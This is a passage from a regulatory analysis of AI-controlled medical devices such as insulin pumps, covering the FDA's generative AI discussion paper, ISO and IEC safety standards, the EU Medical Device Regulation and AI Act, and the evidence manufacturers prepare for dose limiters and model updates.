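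The paper ranks software functions by how independently they act and by how much harm an incorrect output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence:

- information that doesn't direct the user, such as a heart risk score
- information that directs an action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
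- fully autonomous action.

The consequences of an error range from limited to severe. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower in severity than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even at the same level of independence. Advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high even though it is only information, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A generative model that commanded an insulin pump without confirmation would presumably rank near the top on both severity and independence.

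*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two measures to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. Harm becomes more likely with more autonomy because people have fewer chances to catch an error. Neither measure directly counts safeguards outside the model. A cap of 1 unit on automatic doses makes a model's worst error less severe, but the paper's grid doesn't settle how much credit a manufacturer would get for it.

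Under its proposed method of evaluation, the FDA would assess the finished device as users receive it, not the underlying model alone (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The evaluation would therefore include the limiter. However, a good result for the whole device can hide a model that often needs correcting. Manufacturers could address this by reporting the commands before and after the limiter.

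The evaluation would have two stages, loosely based on how physicians qualify. The first is standardized tests, which could include unit conversions, implausible values and repeated runs with the same input. The second checks the device in clinical conditions, possibly through a trial run whose outputs don't affect patients. Not every device would need a prospective clinical study.

### Agentic systems and changing models

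The paper also includes questions about agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own and may use other software as tools. According to Innolitics, the proposed tests would assess whether such a system plans within its safety limits, detects errors in its tools, and stops for a human check before an irreversible action.

The last test is hard to apply to insulin, because every dose is irreversible and a wearer can't approve 288 commands a day. A manufacturer would have to argue that a deterministic limiter could adequately replace most of those checks. The FDA hasn't proposed separate rules for agentic systems and asks whether they need additional evaluation or oversight.

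A device may also depend on a model from an outside company, which can update the model without the device manufacturer's involvement. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for controlling changes range from internal documentation to FDA authorization before each change. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect changes by outside developers. It suggests that these developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device companies could refer to in their applications.

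A limiter inside the pump would enforce the same cap after an unannounced model update, but the new model might still treat the patient worse than the old one did. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by requiring a fixed model version in its contract, or by running the same test cases every night and comparing the answers.

The paper's most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly supports this because a study before launch covers only one version of a model and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to manufacturers, who would save money under this approach. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

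This trade-off is hard to justify for a device that can deliver a fatal dose, because monitoring would reveal a problem only after people were harmed. A tested hard limit could make it more reasonable by capping the harm from the model's unknown errors, as long as the limit also protects against too little therapy.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't link its risk levels to the three existing device classes or specify how much evidence each level would require.

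### Since comments closed

Comments on the FDA's framework for generative AI medical devices closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA has received more than 500, which offer competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports ranking devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences could be, but wants the FDA to refine the framework. It warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful devices and discourage investment.

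Congress may also change the rules. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The Senate health committee is taking comments until December 1. If passed, the bill might give manufacturers another way to update a model, but for now they have to rely on change control plans or new applications.

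The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027, which ends that September, and to finalize its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Final rules for generative AI could take much longer. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance documents years later.

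### ISO 14971: which protection comes first

Most of these rules depend on risk management, for which manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971. They identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable using criteria they have set in advance. If it isn't, they have to consider three types of control in order:

1. **Safer design.** The manufacturer removes the hazard, as OpenAPS did when it left out the bolus command.
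2. **Protective measures.** If the device needs the command, the manufacturer adds a safeguard such as a limiter or an alarm.
3. **Safety information.** For the remaining risk, the manufacturer provides warnings, instructions or training.

A manufacturer can't rely on a warning in the manual if a dose limit is practicable. The standard requires the manufacturer to check that each control is in place and works, which favors a simple rule over a learned safeguard, but it doesn't require the limit to be deterministic or to run on separate hardware.

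The manufacturer must also look for new risks that a control creates. For an insulin limiter, these include ketoacidosis from refused doses.

### IEC 60601-1: safety after a single fault

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to remain free of unacceptable risk when any single fault occurs, including a fault in a safeguard. The device must therefore still be safe if either the limiter or the controller fails while the other works normally.

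For an AI controller, the result depends on whether a dangerous command counts as a fault. If it does, the working limiter stops the command and the device passes. But a trained model might occasionally send dangerous commands while operating as designed. Those commands are part of normal operation, so a broken limiter is the only fault needed to harm the patient. A manufacturer that can't show that such commands are very rare needs either a second safeguard, such as a cap in the pump, or a way to detect a broken limiter quickly.

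Suppose the controller sends a dangerous command on one day in 100. If the limiter breaks and nobody notices, the patient is likely to receive a dangerous dose within a few months. If the device tests the limiter every morning, it will detect the failure within a day, and the chance of a dangerous command in that time is at most about 1 in 100.

The standard also covers the architecture of devices that contain software. Where the risk warrants it, the manufacturer must use techniques such as redundancy, separation of functions, or restrictions on the device's output. A hard limit is a clear example of an output restriction, but the standard presents such restrictions as one of several options.

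### IEC 60601-1-10 and IEC 62304

IEC 60601-1-10 adds requirements for closed-loop controllers. The manufacturer has to specify how the loop should behave, including its output range, response to disturbances and fallback mode, then show that the device meets the specification. The manufacturer must also address alarms and logging. The standard applies to many therapies, so it can't give a maximum dose for any of them. It also doesn't require the software that enforces a limit to be separate from the software that calculates doses.

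IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause: none for class A, non-serious injury for class B, and serious injury or death for class C. When assigning a class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. Class C software needs the most detailed design and testing.

Every part of a program takes the program's highest class unless the manufacturer can justify a lower one for some parts. The manufacturer has to show that a failure in a lower-class part can't disable the part that keeps the patient safe. The standard gives separate processors with no shared resources as an example, but allows other methods if the manufacturer can show that they work. Running the limiter and the neural network as two modules under one operating system would not be enough by itself.

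Putting the 25-line dosing function from GlucOS in class C and the large neural network in class A or B would save a manufacturer work, because class C calls for a kind of detailed design that a network's learned weights don't have. To justify the lower class for the network, the limiter would have to maintain a safe minimum of insulin as well as cap doses, because the network could otherwise cause ketoacidosis by commanding no insulin.

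### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes several of these principles law. It requires manufacturers to control risks in much the same order as ISO 14971 and, for devices that contain software, to eliminate or reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible.

Annex I of the regulation has rules for devices that deliver energy or substances, such as insulin pumps, ventilators and nerve stimulators. Users must be able to set the amount accurately enough for safety, and the device must keep to it. The device must be able to prevent or indicate any dangerous error in that amount, and must have suitable means to prevent, as far as possible, the accidental release of dangerous levels of energy or a substance.

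The last requirement is the closest thing to a general legal duty to fit a limiter. An alarm might be enough to indicate an error in the amount, but it doesn't prevent a release. The manufacturer can still choose the means, and the word "accidental" is open to interpretation. A command for 400 units caused by a software fault is plainly an accident. A 4-unit command based on a wrong meal prediction is harder to classify, because the device delivered the dose the controller was designed to command for that prediction.

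The EU classifies closed-loop insulin systems more strictly than the United States does. A drug pump is normally in class IIa, or in class IIb if the way it delivers the drug could be hazardous. But the EU regulation puts a therapeutic device in class III, the highest class, if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. The regulation gives closed-loop systems as an example. A glucose controller that is class II in the United States can therefore be part of a class III system in the EU.

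In Europe, an independent organization called a notified body must examine a class III device's technical documentation before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer must also conduct a clinical investigation, with some exceptions. It needs the notified body's approval for later changes that could affect safety, so authorization of a change control plan in the United States doesn't allow the same update in Europe.

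### The EU AI Act and its dates

The AI Act applies in addition to the device rules. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. A learned controller in a class III insulin system meets both conditions. A limiter that only follows rules written by people would generally not count as an AI system, although the device rules still apply to it.

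The act's duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of them specifically requires a limiter. The act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. As part of human oversight, a person must be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state. For a vasopressor pump, that state has to be a fallback mode that keeps delivering the drug.

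The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices. The duties apply earlier, from December 2, 2027, to uses the act lists separately, such as hiring or triage of emergency patients. A medical device already on the market by the 2028 date is subject to these duties only if its design later changes significantly. A manufacturer that launches an AI controller in 2027 should therefore check whether later retraining would count as such a change.

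Under the EU AI Act, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for a change that the manufacturer planned in advance and included in the original assessment. This is similar to a US change control plan. The Medical Device Regulation's own approval rules still apply.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the EU AI Act, which would exempt them from most of the direct duties for high-risk AI systems. Manufacturers should check the proposal's status before planning for 2028.

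### From design decision to evidence

The table lists the evidence a manufacturer should prepare for each main design decision. The law requires some of this evidence, and some comes from standards or guidance that a manufacturer can replace with an equally good argument.

| Design decision | Evidence to prepare | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which commands the AI may issue | Hazard analysis; tests showing that the device rejects all other commands | ISO 14971; Medical Device Regulation |
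| The value of each limit | Drug labeling, data on patient differences, and simulation or clinical results at the limits | 21 CFR 862.1356; FDA closed-loop guidance |
| A check inside the pump | Tests with out-of-range, repeated and invalid commands | 21 CFR 880.5730 |
| Separation of limiter and AI | Architecture diagrams; tests in which the AI crashes, overloads the processor or corrupts memory | IEC 62304; IEC 60601-1 |
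| Self-test of the limiter | Proof that the device finds a broken limiter before a dangerous command is likely | IEC 60601-1 |
| Fallback mode | Tests of lost and restored communication; a study of how users respond | 21 CFR 880.5730 and 862.1356; IEC 60601-1-10 |
| Limits that users can change | Permitted ranges; a study showing that users understand the settings | 21 CFR 862.1356; FDA closed-loop guidance |
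| A trained controller | Model design, training and test data, and a comparison with the intended patients | FDA closed-loop guidance; AI Act from August 2028 |
| Model updates behind a fixed limiter | An authorized change control plan; proof that the limiter is unchanged; new performance tests | US law on change control plans; notified body approval in the EU |
| An outside company's generative model | A fixed version or a method of detecting changes; results with and without the limiter | No specific rule yet; FDA discussion paper |
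| Logging | Records of commands, limits, delivered doses, alarms and lost connections | 21 CFR 880.5730; IEC 60601-1-10; AI Act from August 2028 |
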